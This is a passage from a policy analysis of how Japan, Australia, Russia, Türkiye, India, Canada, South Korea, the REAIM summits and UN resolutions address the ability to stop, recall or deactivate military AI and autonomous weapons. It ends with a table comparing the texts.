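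The second prohibition is also narrow, covering only weapons that involve no appropriate level of human judgement and that people cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. A weapon that a commander launches and then cannot recall is probably not prohibited, because the commander judged the attack beforehand. The foreign ministry accepts that what counts as "meaningful" involvement may vary with the weapon and its operational status. It also acknowledges that IHL does not explicitly mention human involvement, but argues for such involvement because a weapon without it may harm civilians unexpectedly and leave nobody clearly responsible.

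Japan wanted the CCW talks to produce effective rules but did not consider it necessary for them to be legally binding. It also wanted to keep the talks on LAWS separate from discussions of other military AI. On 11 April 2025, it sent the United Nations a second paper, on that wider subject, titled *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the foreign ministry repeats, almost word for word, the Declaration's measure that military AI should have well-defined uses, but not the measure on disengaging or deactivating systems. The paper warns that AI could cause escalation and insists on human involvement, but it does not discuss stopping a system. For decision-support software, Japan's UN papers therefore add nothing to the Declaration's measures.

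### Australia's method for ethical AI

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the research organisation of its defence department, published a report in 2021 on managing ethical risks in AI projects. It grew out of a 2019 workshop, whose participants raised 20 topics. Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* sorts these under five "facets":

- Responsibility, which concerns the people who answer for what a system does.
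- Governance, or the means of controlling it.
- Trust, meaning the grounds that people have for relying on it.
- Law, which covers the conditions for using it legally.
- Traceability, or the records that it leaves of its actions.

The ability to stop a system fits best under governance, but the other facets are also relevant. A commander responsible for a drone needs to know whether anyone can recall it, and investigators need a record of whether anyone tried.

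Several of the 20 topics raise the subject of stopping, though none has it as its title. One is "protected symbols and surrender". If soldiers raise a white flag after an uncrewed vehicle has begun to attack them, the vehicle has to recognise the flag or a person has to call off the attack. A human crew faces the same problem in the Australian military manual's example of an aircrew that finds a protective emblem on its target. "De-escalation" and "authority pathway" are also relevant, because breaking off a confrontation is a form of stopping and someone needs the authority to order it.

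In the report, Defence Science and Technology Group gives developers questions to ask and methods that may be relevant to their project, but no single set of ethical principles. GovTech Review's *Defence publishes AI ethics technical paper* describes the report's three tools: a checklist, a risk matrix, and a plan for showing that a project meets its legal and ethical obligations. A team that uses them well could discover that it has no way to stop its system. But a technical report cannot require a project manager to fill in a checklist or fit an abort link. The Japanese guideline has more authority because a Japanese project can be cancelled for failing a review.

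The Defence Science and Technology Group's later *Case Study*, a collaboration that included the prime minister's department, applies the method to planned software for tactical command and control. Its discussion of the facets has about fourteen pages on governance and four on responsibility. Control of this kind of software has to cover both the program and the orders it has already helped to write.

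### The "System of Control"

Australia had presented a broader idea to the CCW's expert group in 2019. It argued that people control a weapon through many decisions, spread over design, testing, training, authorisation and use, and not only at the moment it attacks. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists the paper, "Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems", among that year's submissions. Like the Chinese and Japanese papers, it is not binding.

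Stopping a weapon is part of using it, but the means of stopping it depend on every earlier stage. For a loitering munition, engineers would have to fit a receiver, and testers would have to measure how long an abort takes when an enemy is jamming the link. Instructors would teach operators to recognise a bus in a poor image. The commander who authorises the mission would decide whether to launch where the link might fail. If they had all done their part, the operator could then send the abort command.

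The main strength of the Australian idea is that a sequence of controls can cover both the technical ability to stop a system and the training and authority a person needs to use it. Under the American governable principle, engineers should provide the ability to stop a system, but the principle does not mention training or authority.

However, dividing control into stages does not by itself oblige anyone to provide a stop command. Designers might leave out the receiver needed for one because they expect commanders to limit the search area, while commanders choose a large area because they assume the weapon can be recalled. It is unconfirmed whether the 2019 paper guards against this by requiring an abort function at a particular stage.

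Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) treats the System of Control as an attempt to connect general principles with engineering practice. It argues that there is usually no structure for applying the principles and no legal standard that performance tests can measure. An authorising officer cannot measure "human control" on its own. A measurable standard for stopping a weapon might require an abort command to take effect within five seconds in 99 of 100 trials, including trials with jamming. The officer could then refuse to use a weapon that failed.

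When the article appeared in April 2024, Australia had not published its own principles for responsible military AI. It is unclear whether the defence department has since issued a binding AI policy, and whether Australia's government-wide AI policy exempts defence. A binding policy could turn the questions in the 2021 method into duties. Without one, the obligation to stop an attack rests on Article 57, and whether a new weapon has the equipment to do so depends on its legal review and on what the department orders from its suppliers.

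### A system already in service

The two approaches differ most once a system is operating. Suppose an uncrewed combat boat has been in service for two years. After a software update, it begins to mistake fishing boats for hostile craft, and a sailor watching its camera notices.

In Japan, the reviews should have ensured that the sailor had some form of control over the boat and that the makers could correct the software. They may also have exposed the weakness before the boat entered service. But the last technical review comes before operation begins. The ministry considers it good practice for units to try out prototypes and then take over managing the risks. The guideline does not specify when the unit must stop using the boat, how quickly it must act, or whether it must also recall other boats with the same software. Britain's JSP 936, by contrast, requires staff to take a misbehaving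 system out of use. The Japanese guideline also does not make clear whether the update itself counts as development and needs a new review. It does not cover the operating stage, where these questions arise, though other rules of the Japanese forces may answer them.

Australia's idea covers that stage. The person who authorised the boat's mission should have set its limits, and the sailor should have had training. But a sequence of controls does not specify which one overrides the others. If the sailor may only report the fault and the commander is asleep, the boat may fire before anyone with the authority to stop it hears the report. The 2021 method could prompt a project team to decide this in advance, but does not require it.

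Japan's reviews come at the right time to ensure that the equipment for stopping a system is included, while Australia's sequence is better suited to ensuring that someone uses it. As in Britain, a record of who can stop the system, how and how quickly would remove much of the uncertainty. If Japan's final technical review required this record, the unit could receive it with the boat.

The ministry has reason to settle the matter soon. Pressure to use AI in operations has grown since the end of 2025, when a factsheet from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) still listed the guideline, and faster operations leave the sailor on the camera less time to notice a fishing boat. Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the ministry called for the greatest possible use of AI, with humans still involved. The ministry had studied how American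 forces used AI to select targets and means of attack in the fighting with Iran. One official warned that Japan would find it difficult to operate alongside the United States if its forces could not keep up.

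## Russia, Türkiye, India, Canada and South Korea

Russia opposes any new law on autonomous weapons, but it has told the United Nations that the control systems of these weapons should allow them to be deactivated. No requirement in Japan's guideline is as direct. India lists automatic deactivation among the safeguards that states might adopt voluntarily. Türkiye was ready to join the CCW consensus of September 2026 on the understanding that the text's references to human control set no new legal standard. The positions of Canada and South Korea are harder to determine from their national texts, but both joined the 2022 allied proposal at the CCW that listed self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms.

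### Russia's three references to deactivation

In 2024 Russia sent the UN Secretary-General its views on LAWS, in response to a General Assembly resolution. The submission described human control as an important constraint on these weapons and referred to stopping them in three passages, some more strongly worded than others.

One is a general statement about design, that the control system "should provide for intervention by a human operator or the upper-level control system", including "partial or complete deactivation". Partial deactivation could be useful for an armed ground robot, which might then be unable to fire but still able to drive back. But an "upper-level control system" could be a program that manages a whole group of robots, so the wording does not guarantee that a person can stop any of them. The Defense Innovation Board's phrase "human or automated" did not guarantee this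 either.

Russia lists eight means of control, one of which is "timely intervention and deactivation". The others include reliability, limits on targets, duration and area, realistic testing, trained operators and checks on production. Russia leaves the choice of methods to each state and accepts means "other than direct control". A government could therefore choose a reliable weapon with a small search area and no way to stop it.

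The most explicit passage about a person's role is in a list of measures that "could be effective" in reducing risk. The list includes continuous monitoring by an operator and "emergency termination of a combat mission by operator's command". These measures are close to what the ICRC wants, but they are only suggestions.

Russia's definition of LAWS narrows all three passages. It covers only fully autonomous unmanned equipment "other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance normally includes munitions, so a loitering munition that searches for tanks may fall outside the definition. An operator who watches a weapon continuously and can end its mission is surely involved, so a literal reading would also exclude weapons with the controls that Russia recommends, much as China's 2018 definition excluded weapons with an off switch. Russia probably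 means that the weapon can finish its mission alone, whether or not anybody is watching.

Russia's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a CCW working paper, commits Russia to keeping human control over LAWS however advanced they become, but does not mention deactivation and again leaves the methods to states. Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, an analysis of the Russian position, explains that Russia thinks commanders can keep oversight through mission planning and "abort authority" without approving every engagement.

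Russia also takes an unusual view of the operator, arguing in both papers that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm caused by an operator's errors, mental state, and moral or religious attitudes. An operator's conscience may also lead them to call off an attack, and Russia does not explain how it would keep that benefit while reducing the influence of conscience.

These diplomatic papers contain no instructions for Russian engineers. Russia's 2022 concept on the use of AI in weapons would be better evidence of what the country expects from its forces, but it is unconfirmed whether it lists operator intervention or deactivation as a form of control.

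### Türkiye's reading of the 2026 report

On 4 September 2026, shortly before the expert group met to adopt its report, Türkiye put its interpretation of the text on record. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

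Türkiye's reading is compatible with a stop command, because an operator who can abort an attack does not have to control the weapon constantly. The operator only needs to notice a problem and reach the weapon in time. But like British policy, Türkiye's reading also allows phases in which nobody can reach the weapon.

Türkiye added that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. The measure on mission parameters in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS was meant to prevent a system from changing them significantly without human intervention. Navigation raises few difficulties, but self-protection can involve force. Without changing any parameters, an uncrewed boat authorised to defend itself might fire on a fishing vessel that came too close. The fishing crew's safety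 would then depend on whether someone could stop the attack.

The statement also affects the dispute over what existing law requires. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the treaty's duty to cancel or suspend an attack does not bind it. Türkiye said that "must" in the report reflects only the obligations each state already has, and it declined to acknowledge that the passages using the word express settled customary law. Anyone arguing that Türkiye must be able to stop its weapons would first have to show that customary law contains the duty to cancel, and then that this duty implies having the equipment to do so. Türkiye did not deny that it has a duty to call off unlawful attacks.

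Türkiye's position on military AI in general is less guarded. Its *Submission of views on the Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace*, sent to the United Nations in 2025, calls for human control, judgement and oversight to remain central to decisions. It warns that wrong decisions by AI-enabled systems could cause mistargeting and civilian casualties. To address this, it proposes registers that make decisions traceable and clear definitions of who is responsible, both of which help mainly after a mistake. The submission includes no means of stopping a system, and mentions disabling military systems only as a possible effect of a cyberattack.

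UNODA also lists a Turkish working paper among the documents of the 2026 sessions, but whether it addresses deactivation is unconfirmed. As a NATO member, Türkiye is committed to the alliance's governability principle. That commitment is political, so it does not conflict with the statement in Geneva.

### India's voluntary and automatic safeguard

India addresses stopping military AI most clearly in its May 2025 working paper for the CCW talks, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The paper supports the voluntary adoption of technical safeguards, which may include "in-built fail-safe mechanisms and automatic deactivation features". India would prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. For all other LAWS, it wants regulations on use, which each state would implement under its own policies.

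The paper does not mention a human stop command, and India's narrow definition of LAWS may explain why. India considers a weapon fully autonomous only if humans are "out of the loop" when it identifies, selects and engages a target. India would exclude weapons already in use with a human "on the loop", which usually means a person who supervises and can intervene, for example by aborting an attack. For the weapons still covered, an automatic stop mechanism may be the only kind that works. India also wants the rules to cover only LAWS designed for use against humans, so a government could argue that a munition built to destroy tanks is exempt.

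Two months earlier, the Indian delegation had tried to soften the Chair's draft. According to India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), it proposed deleting "human control" throughout and keeping only "human judgement", which it considered broad enough to include intervention. It pointed out that control is also possible through software. It preferred "States are encouraged to" over "should" for measures to reduce risk. In a statement that September, India (2025) again questioned the combined term "control and judgement", recalling that the group had agreed in 2019 only that human judgement was essential.

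India's opposition to international rules on weapon design is difficult to reconcile with its own safeguard, an automatic deactivation feature, which engineers have to design into the weapon. In March 2025 the Indian delegation argued that legal obligations at the design and development stage would "stall innovation and hamper R&D". India did support measures that states could write into their own design guidelines, so it objects mainly to an international obligation.

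A domestic framework already exists. On 17 October 2024 India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework for the armed forces, along with guidelines for developers and evaluators. DRDO (2024), the government's defence research organisation, named five principles:

- reliability and robustness
- safety and security
- transparency
- fairness
- privacy

None of the names refers to human control or to stopping a system. A stop function would fit best under safety, but it is unconfirmed whether the detailed criteria include one. At the launch, General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff, stressed that AI must withstand attacks from adversaries. Engineers could respond by protecting the abort link against forged commands, or by leaving it out because an enemy might exploit it.

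*AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, a later submission by India to the United Nations, calls human judgement and oversight essential and says the government "is developing" the ETAI framework. The submission does not mention stopping, disengaging or deactivating a system.

### What Canada and South Korea have published

*The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) commits Canada's defence department to using AI to "augment, not replace, human action and decision making". It requires people to always check the output against expert judgement.

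These commitments suit decision-support software. The strategy describes an experiment in which algorithms used sensor data to predict failures on Canadian warships. The algorithms identified the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time, but also raised false alarms. An engineer can ignore a false alarm, so checking the output is nearly as good as an off switch. Checking offers little protection once a system acts on its own output.

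The strategy promised an implementation directive that would set out responsibilities and timelines. A requirement that AI systems can be stopped would fit naturally there, but it is unconfirmed whether the directive or the strategy's own chapter on ethics, safety and trust contains one. *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future*, published by Canada's Department of National Defence in June 2026, describes the AI Centre, which the department set up in 2024 to carry out the strategy. The centre was developing governance frameworks, playbooks and an inventory of AI projects. The article mentions neither the directive nor any means of stopping a system.

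Canada's defence department and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also hosted a briefing on military procurement at the CCW session of March 2026. According to the notice on the UNODA page, procurement is the phase when buyers specify how people and machines will interact. A buyer who wants an abort command needs to ask for one then. Canada's clearest commitment on the ability to stop military AI is NATO's governability principle, which it accepted as a member of the alliance. It has not yet published a more specific rule.

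South Korea has no such alliance text, and it is unconfirmed whether its defence ministry has issued guidance on stopping AI systems; the available accounts concern adoption and standards. Financial News' *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched* (2025) reports that the Defense Technology Quality Institute had begun to develop standards for the safety and reliability of weapons that use AI. Such standards could specify how quickly a stop command must work, if the working group chose to cover it. The Ministry of National Defense's *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation* (2025) reports that the defence minister chaired a meeting in November 2025 to review progress on defence AI policy.

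*국방 AI 자율 소프트웨어 정책에 관한 고찰*, a conference paper by the Korean researchers 이, 권 and 김, recommends writing "meaningful human control" into Korean law and setting up a defence AI ethics committee. This suggests that the law did not yet contain the principle. The paper is weak evidence, though, because it wrongly describes the American Directive 3000.09 as requiring meaningful human control of every autonomous weapon. Even if parliament adopted the proposal, "meaningful human control" would leave open whether control includes an abort command, as the phrase has in Britain.

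At the CCW in March 2025, South Korea suggested that risk-reduction measures should not hamper progress in science and technology. The suggestion appears only in passing in India's record of the session, which is not enough to show that South Korea opposes a deactivation requirement.

### Accepting the method without the duty

Russia and India accept deactivation as a sensible feature but resist a new international duty to provide it. They usually argue that IHL is already sufficient. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia, the United States and others made this argument against a binding instrument.

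The argument is awkward when applied to stopping a weapon. The ICRC maintains that IHL already requires a technical means of stopping autonomous weapons, in which case a treaty clause would only restate an existing duty. If IHL does not require it, a state can lawfully leave out a feature that Russia itself says the control system should have.

A defender of the Russian position could reply that national measures can fill this gap better than a treaty, because an abort link that works for a ground robot may be useless for a vehicle deep under water. This is a good objection to a uniform rule, but it is less persuasive against a flexible one such as the Franco-German proposal of 2021, which would have required the ability to deactivate a weapon unless that was technically infeasible. CCW states have also agreed on a binding technical standard before, in the 1996 mines protocol, which specifies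 even the permitted failure rate.

Enforcement may be a stronger reason for reluctance. To prove that a stop command works, a state might have to disclose how its software behaves, what happens when the signal fails and how an enemy could trigger a shutdown. Türkiye told the expert group that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A treaty could avoid such disclosure by relying on each state's own tests, but other governments would then have to trust the results.

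A government can oppose a treaty and still want to be able to stop its weapons. The United States has resisted a binding agreement, but its own Directive 3000.09 contains a rule on ending engagements. A similar directive from Russia, India or Türkiye would be better evidence of that government's intentions than anything its diplomats have said in Geneva.

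## The REAIM summits and the UN General Assembly

None of the three documents that states endorsed at the REAIM summits on military AI mentions disengagement or deactivation, although Russia and India have suggested deactivation in their own papers. The summit documents use broader terms such as "safeguards" and "human oversight". The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, mainly to support further talks. Governments and the ICRC made more specific proposals for stopping a weapon in their submissions to the UN Secretary-General, but these do not represent the Assembly's position.

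### From "human oversight" to "loss of control"

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, which bring companies, academics and campaigners together with governments. Each summit produced a non-binding document. REAIM (2023) issued the Call to Action in The Hague, and REAIM (2024) issued the Blueprint for Action in Seoul. The Pathways to Action, issued in A Coruña in February 2026, was meant to put the first two documents' principles into practice. The table lists the passages that come closest to addressing how to stop a system.

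| Document and paragraph | Words | Bearing on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 12 | "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" | An overseer may need a way to stop the system |
| Blueprint, 9(d) | "appropriate safeguards to reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences" | A stop command could be such a safeguard |
| Blueprint, 9(e) | "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Control could include calling off an attack |
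| Blueprint, 10 | "continuous monitoring processes" | People have to notice a fault first, but states commit only to discussing such measures |
| Pathways, 1 | "loss of control" | A risk that states should understand better |
| Pathways, 9 | "monitoring and decommissioning" | Decommissioning ends a system's service, usually for reasons other than a fault |
| Pathways, 10 | "both actions and omissions" | Someone could be accountable for failing to stop a system |
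| Pathways, 14 | "unanticipated, emergent behaviours" | States should consider these risks, which might lead them to plan a shutdown |
| Pathways, 19 and 20 | "system/interface design" and "clear chains of command and control" | These could settle how people stop a system and who may order it |

Paragraph 12 of the Call to Action adds that oversight must take account of "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". Operators who have only seconds to react need early warnings and few weapons to watch at once. But a ministry could instead decide that its operators are too slow to oversee a weapon and that a stop control would be useless to them. The paragraph only affirms the importance of safeguards and oversight, so a state could defend either choice.

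The Pathways to Action is the first of the three documents to name loss of control as a risk, but it contains no measure for regaining control or shutting a system down. The best indirect argument for such a measure is in paragraph 10, under which states and individuals remain accountable for omissions as well as actions throughout a system's life. A sailor who sees that an uncrewed boat is about to fire on fishermen and does nothing has arguably made such an omission. If the boat has no stop control, it would be unfair to blame the sailor, and the omission belongs to whoever decided not to fit one.

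Under the Pathways, governments should also consider crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation. If two patrol drones from opposing sides began reacting to each other's manoeuvres, the governments could use a hotline to agree to withdraw them. Each government could carry out the agreement only if it could still recall its own drone.

### Points 9(d) and 9(e) of the Blueprint

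Most of the work that makes malfunctions less likely, such as improving the data and testing the software, happens before anyone uses the system. An abort command can limit the harm from a malfunction that has already begun, so it fits the reference to "unintended consequences" in point 9(d).

"Unintended consequences" is also broader than the "unintended behavior" in the American governable principle. It covers a case like Grdelica, where the bomb worked as designed but nobody intended to kill the passengers. However, point 9(d) would not require a way to divert such a bomb, because checking for trains beforehand would also be a safeguard.

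Under point 9(e), "appropriate human involvement" has to continue through development, deployment and use. It includes "appropriate measures that relate to" human judgement and control over the use of force. States have argued over "judgement" and "control" in the CCW talks, where the United States and India preferred "judgement". Because the text uses both terms, one government can cite the officer who approved a launch, while another can cite the link that lets it abort one. The words "relate to" weaken the point further, since they cover measures as indirect as a training course on judgement.

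Point 9 is at least broad. The Blueprint lists decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations among the uses that may deserve particular attention. The need for safeguards therefore extends to software that ranks targets, which the CCW's description of LAWS leaves out.

### Who endorsed the documents

At the end of the Hague summit, Minister Hoekstra said that more than 60 countries had endorsed the Call to Action (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). Other counts are lower. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives more than 50, including China and the United States.

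Sixty-one states supported the Blueprint, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), though more than 90 sent representatives to the ministerial meeting. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, appears to describe China as endorsing neither of the first two documents. But it mentions only a "blueprint for action", so the description probably applies only to the second.

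In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed the Pathways to Action on the day. Three weeks later, RSIS counted 40. By July 2026, the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 states, including Britain, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, South Korea and Türkiye, but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

Fewer countries signed even though Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands had held five regional consultations before the summit with help from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, 2026). Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026). RSIS adds that the organisers had planned the summit for 2025 and that governments seemed to lose momentum during the delay.

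### What general wording gains and loses

A word such as "safeguards" lets governments with different weapons and legal views sign the same text. It also covers systems that are dangerous to shut down and methods that engineers have yet to invent. This breadth may help explain why China endorsed the REAIM text in 2023 but, by late 2024, had not endorsed the more explicit Political Declaration.

General wording does not seem to have brought in many extra states. The Declaration had 58 endorsements in November 2024, almost as many as the Blueprint. The Pathways to Action is no more specific about stopping than the earlier documents, and fewer states endorsed it than either of them. The Blueprint could probably have included "such as the ability to deactivate a system" in point 9(d) without losing much support.

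The Blueprint's wording is general enough for governments to interpret it as they wish. On a background page for the 2026 summit, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the Blueprint contains principles to ensure "meaningful human control". The Blueprint does not use that phrase, and its point 9(e) requires much less. Another government could decide that careful planning before launch satisfies that point, and nothing in the document would rule out that reading.

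Participants have long said that principles are not enough. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, said after the Seoul summit that states needed to turn them into concrete actions. The Pathways to Action adds some practical measures, such as incident reporting and training before operational use, but none of the three documents makes clear whether a drone needs an abort command.

RSIS suggests that a fourth summit, if there is one, may need to move away from outcome documents and work on ways to implement limits. The ability to stop military AI would be a suitable subject. The Pathways to Action already encourages table-top exercises, and one could test how long an order to switch off faulty targeting software takes to reach every headquarters that uses it.

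### The expert commission's report

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) at the first summit to give governments more detailed advice. Byung-se Yun chaired the commission, and its 17 other members included computer scientists, lawyers and specialists in military strategy. The commission published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025, after receiving comments from several defence ministries and an ICRC staff member.

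The commission is more specific than the summit documents about when to act. Its central idea, "responsibility by design", is that developers should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage. An engineer could apply this idea by including an abort link in the first specification, or instead by designing strict limits on area and time.

The commission made five core recommendations, which RSIS summarises:

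- Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
- Conclude a binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- Establish a permanent forum for dialogue.
- Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge.

None of the commission's five core recommendations concerns stopping a system. The commission also made more detailed recommendations for each stage of a system's life, but it is unconfirmed whether these mention deactivation. According to RSIS, the states' Pathways to Action reflects only the first two core recommendations.

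### The Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly and in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on each text before the full Assembly does.

| Subject | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS (78/241) | First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| LAWS (78/241) | Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
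| LAWS (79/62) | Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| LAWS (80/57) | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| LAWS (80/57) | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| LAWS (2026 text) | First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |
| AI in the military domain (80/58) | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

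Austria led the first resolution on LAWS. In it, states asked the Secretary-General to collect views on these weapons and on "the role of humans in the use of force", as Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023) reports. In 2024 the Assembly approved informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) attributes the lack of a mandate for treaty negotiations to a few states, notably the United States. However, the United States did not vote against the resolution. According to the United Nations, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia did.

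Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025. That autumn's resolution went a little further. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it stressed the importance of the human role for accountability and legal compliance. It also called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation". The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a slightly more favourable vote in the full Assembly than in the committee.

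The "role of humans" is an even looser phrase than "human involvement", since a person who only launches a munition has a role in the use of force. The passages that the United Nations and campaigners quote from these resolutions are about risks, accountability and further talks. It is unconfirmed whether the full texts mention deactivation.

When the Assembly backed the CCW's elements, it gave some support to a text that would later include a measure on deactivation, but it did not endorse the measure itself. It voted more than two weeks before the Chair's December draft was dated, and the expert group could still change or delete the measure.

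The First Committee's 2026 text called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and that China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the nine countries that abstained. Earlier that month, the United States had proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument.

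Anews reports that in November the ICRC urged states to act on the call by 163 states. The CCW's review conference had by then agreed to develop an instrument but not to negotiate a treaty. A majority in the General Assembly could not override the CCW's consensus rule. The Assembly could start its own negotiations, but any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the five opponents include some of the main military powers.

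### Military AI in general, and nuclear command

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject of REAIM to the General Assembly. On 24 December 2024, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which covers AI in the military domain as a whole and is therefore a more natural place than the LAWS resolutions to discuss stopping decision-support software. The Assembly also used the resolution to request another report from the Secretary-General.

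The next resolution, 80/58, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva about that report, including "existing and emerging normative proposals". RSIS described the exchanges, scheduled for three days in June 2026, as a chance to recover lost momentum. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Korean Culture and Information Service, 2026) reports that the UN adopted a further joint resolution in 2026.

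Resolution 80/58 received 167 votes, nearly four times the number of states that endorsed the Pathways to Action. But voting to hold a three-day discussion commits a government to much less than endorsing a list of measures for its own armed forces, so the vote does not mean that most governments accept REAIM's principles.

The Assembly used firmer language about nuclear weapons. In resolution 80/23 of 2025, it demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI. If software screening satellite data for a nuclear command started to report missile launches that had not happened, the officers who control the system should presumably be able to bypass the software and examine the data themselves. Switching off the whole system could be more dangerous, because it might cut them off from their own forces. They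 would need to be able to deactivate a single function, an ability that the quoted demand does not specify.

North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against this resolution, along with three states without nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. According to RSIS, the nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

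The 2024 Blueprint contained a similar passage on maintaining human control and involvement for actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", and the United States endorsed the Blueprint. The word "sovereign" may have made the passage easier to accept, because it left the decisions with each government. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 could also help explain the American vote against the resolution, but not why France and Britain voted against it too. The Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons.

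### What states told the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General's report on LAWS appeared in August 2024. Human Rights Watch counts 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. Several texts that governments and the ICRC sent that year are more specific about stopping such weapons than the quoted parts of the resolutions. Russia, Japan and the ICRC, for example, each proposed some form of deactivation.

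These views appear in the UN's records, but they are those of the submitters, not the Assembly. In their 2025 submissions on military AI in general, Japan and Türkiye proposed no means of stopping a system.

A government's vote also does not reliably show its views on the ability to stop military AI. Russia voted against the LAWS resolution in December 2024, but that same year it recommended ways to deactivate such weapons.

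## The texts compared on three kinds of system

None of the main texts gives a figure for how fast a military AI system must stop, and only a few make clear that a person must be able to stop it. In the table, "silent" means that a text either has no provision on stopping or has one that doesn't answer the question.

| Text | What can be stopped | By whom or what | Trigger | How fast | Obligation |
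|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57(2)(b) (1977) | An attack | Silent, but probably anyone who learns the facts | The target is not military or has special protection, or the harm would be excessive | Silent | Binding on parties, as a duty to stop |
| US governable principle (2020) | Deployed AI systems of every kind | Silent | Unintended behaviour | Silent | Department policy ("will"), to have the means |
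| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | A weapon's engagement, or one of its functions | The weapon itself or an operator | The weapon cannot finish within the intended time and area | For supervised weapons, before damage becomes unacceptable | Internal order |
| NATO strategy (2021) | AI applications | Silent | Unintended behaviour | Silent | Political commitment to be able to respond, with stopping as an example |
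| Political Declaration (November 2023) | Deployed AI systems | Silent | Unintended behaviour | Silent | Political commitment ("should"), with stopping as an example |
| China's working paper (2022) | An autonomous weapon | "Human beings" | None needed | "At any time" | Proposal |
| ICRC recommendation (2021) | An autonomous weapon | The people supervising it | None needed | "Timely" | Recommendation for a treaty |
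| CCW guiding principles (2019) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Agreed by consensus, not binding |
| GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) | LAWS | Silent on who deactivates; a built-in mechanism is enough | Silent | "Timely" for deactivation, silent for built-in mechanisms | Draft ("should") |
| British JSP 936 (2024) | The use or development of an AI system | Ministry staff | Serious harm or the risk of it, or behaviour outside acceptable bounds | Silent | Internal instruction ("must"), to stop |
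| French ethics committee (2021) | The mission of a partially autonomous weapon | The chain of command, and possibly an emergency device | Silent for cancelling a mission | Silent | Advice |
| Japan's guideline (2025) | Silent, except in a quotation from the Political Declaration | Silent | Silent | Silent | Ministry guideline |
| Australia's method (2021) | Left to each project | Left to each project | Left to each project | Left to each project | Technical advice |
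| Russia's submission (2024) | LAWS, partly or completely | An operator or an "upper-level control system" | Silent | "Timely" | National views, with methods left to states |
| India's working paper (2025) | LAWS | An automatic feature | Silent | Silent | Voluntary |
| REAIM documents (2023 to 2026) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Political commitment to safeguards in general |

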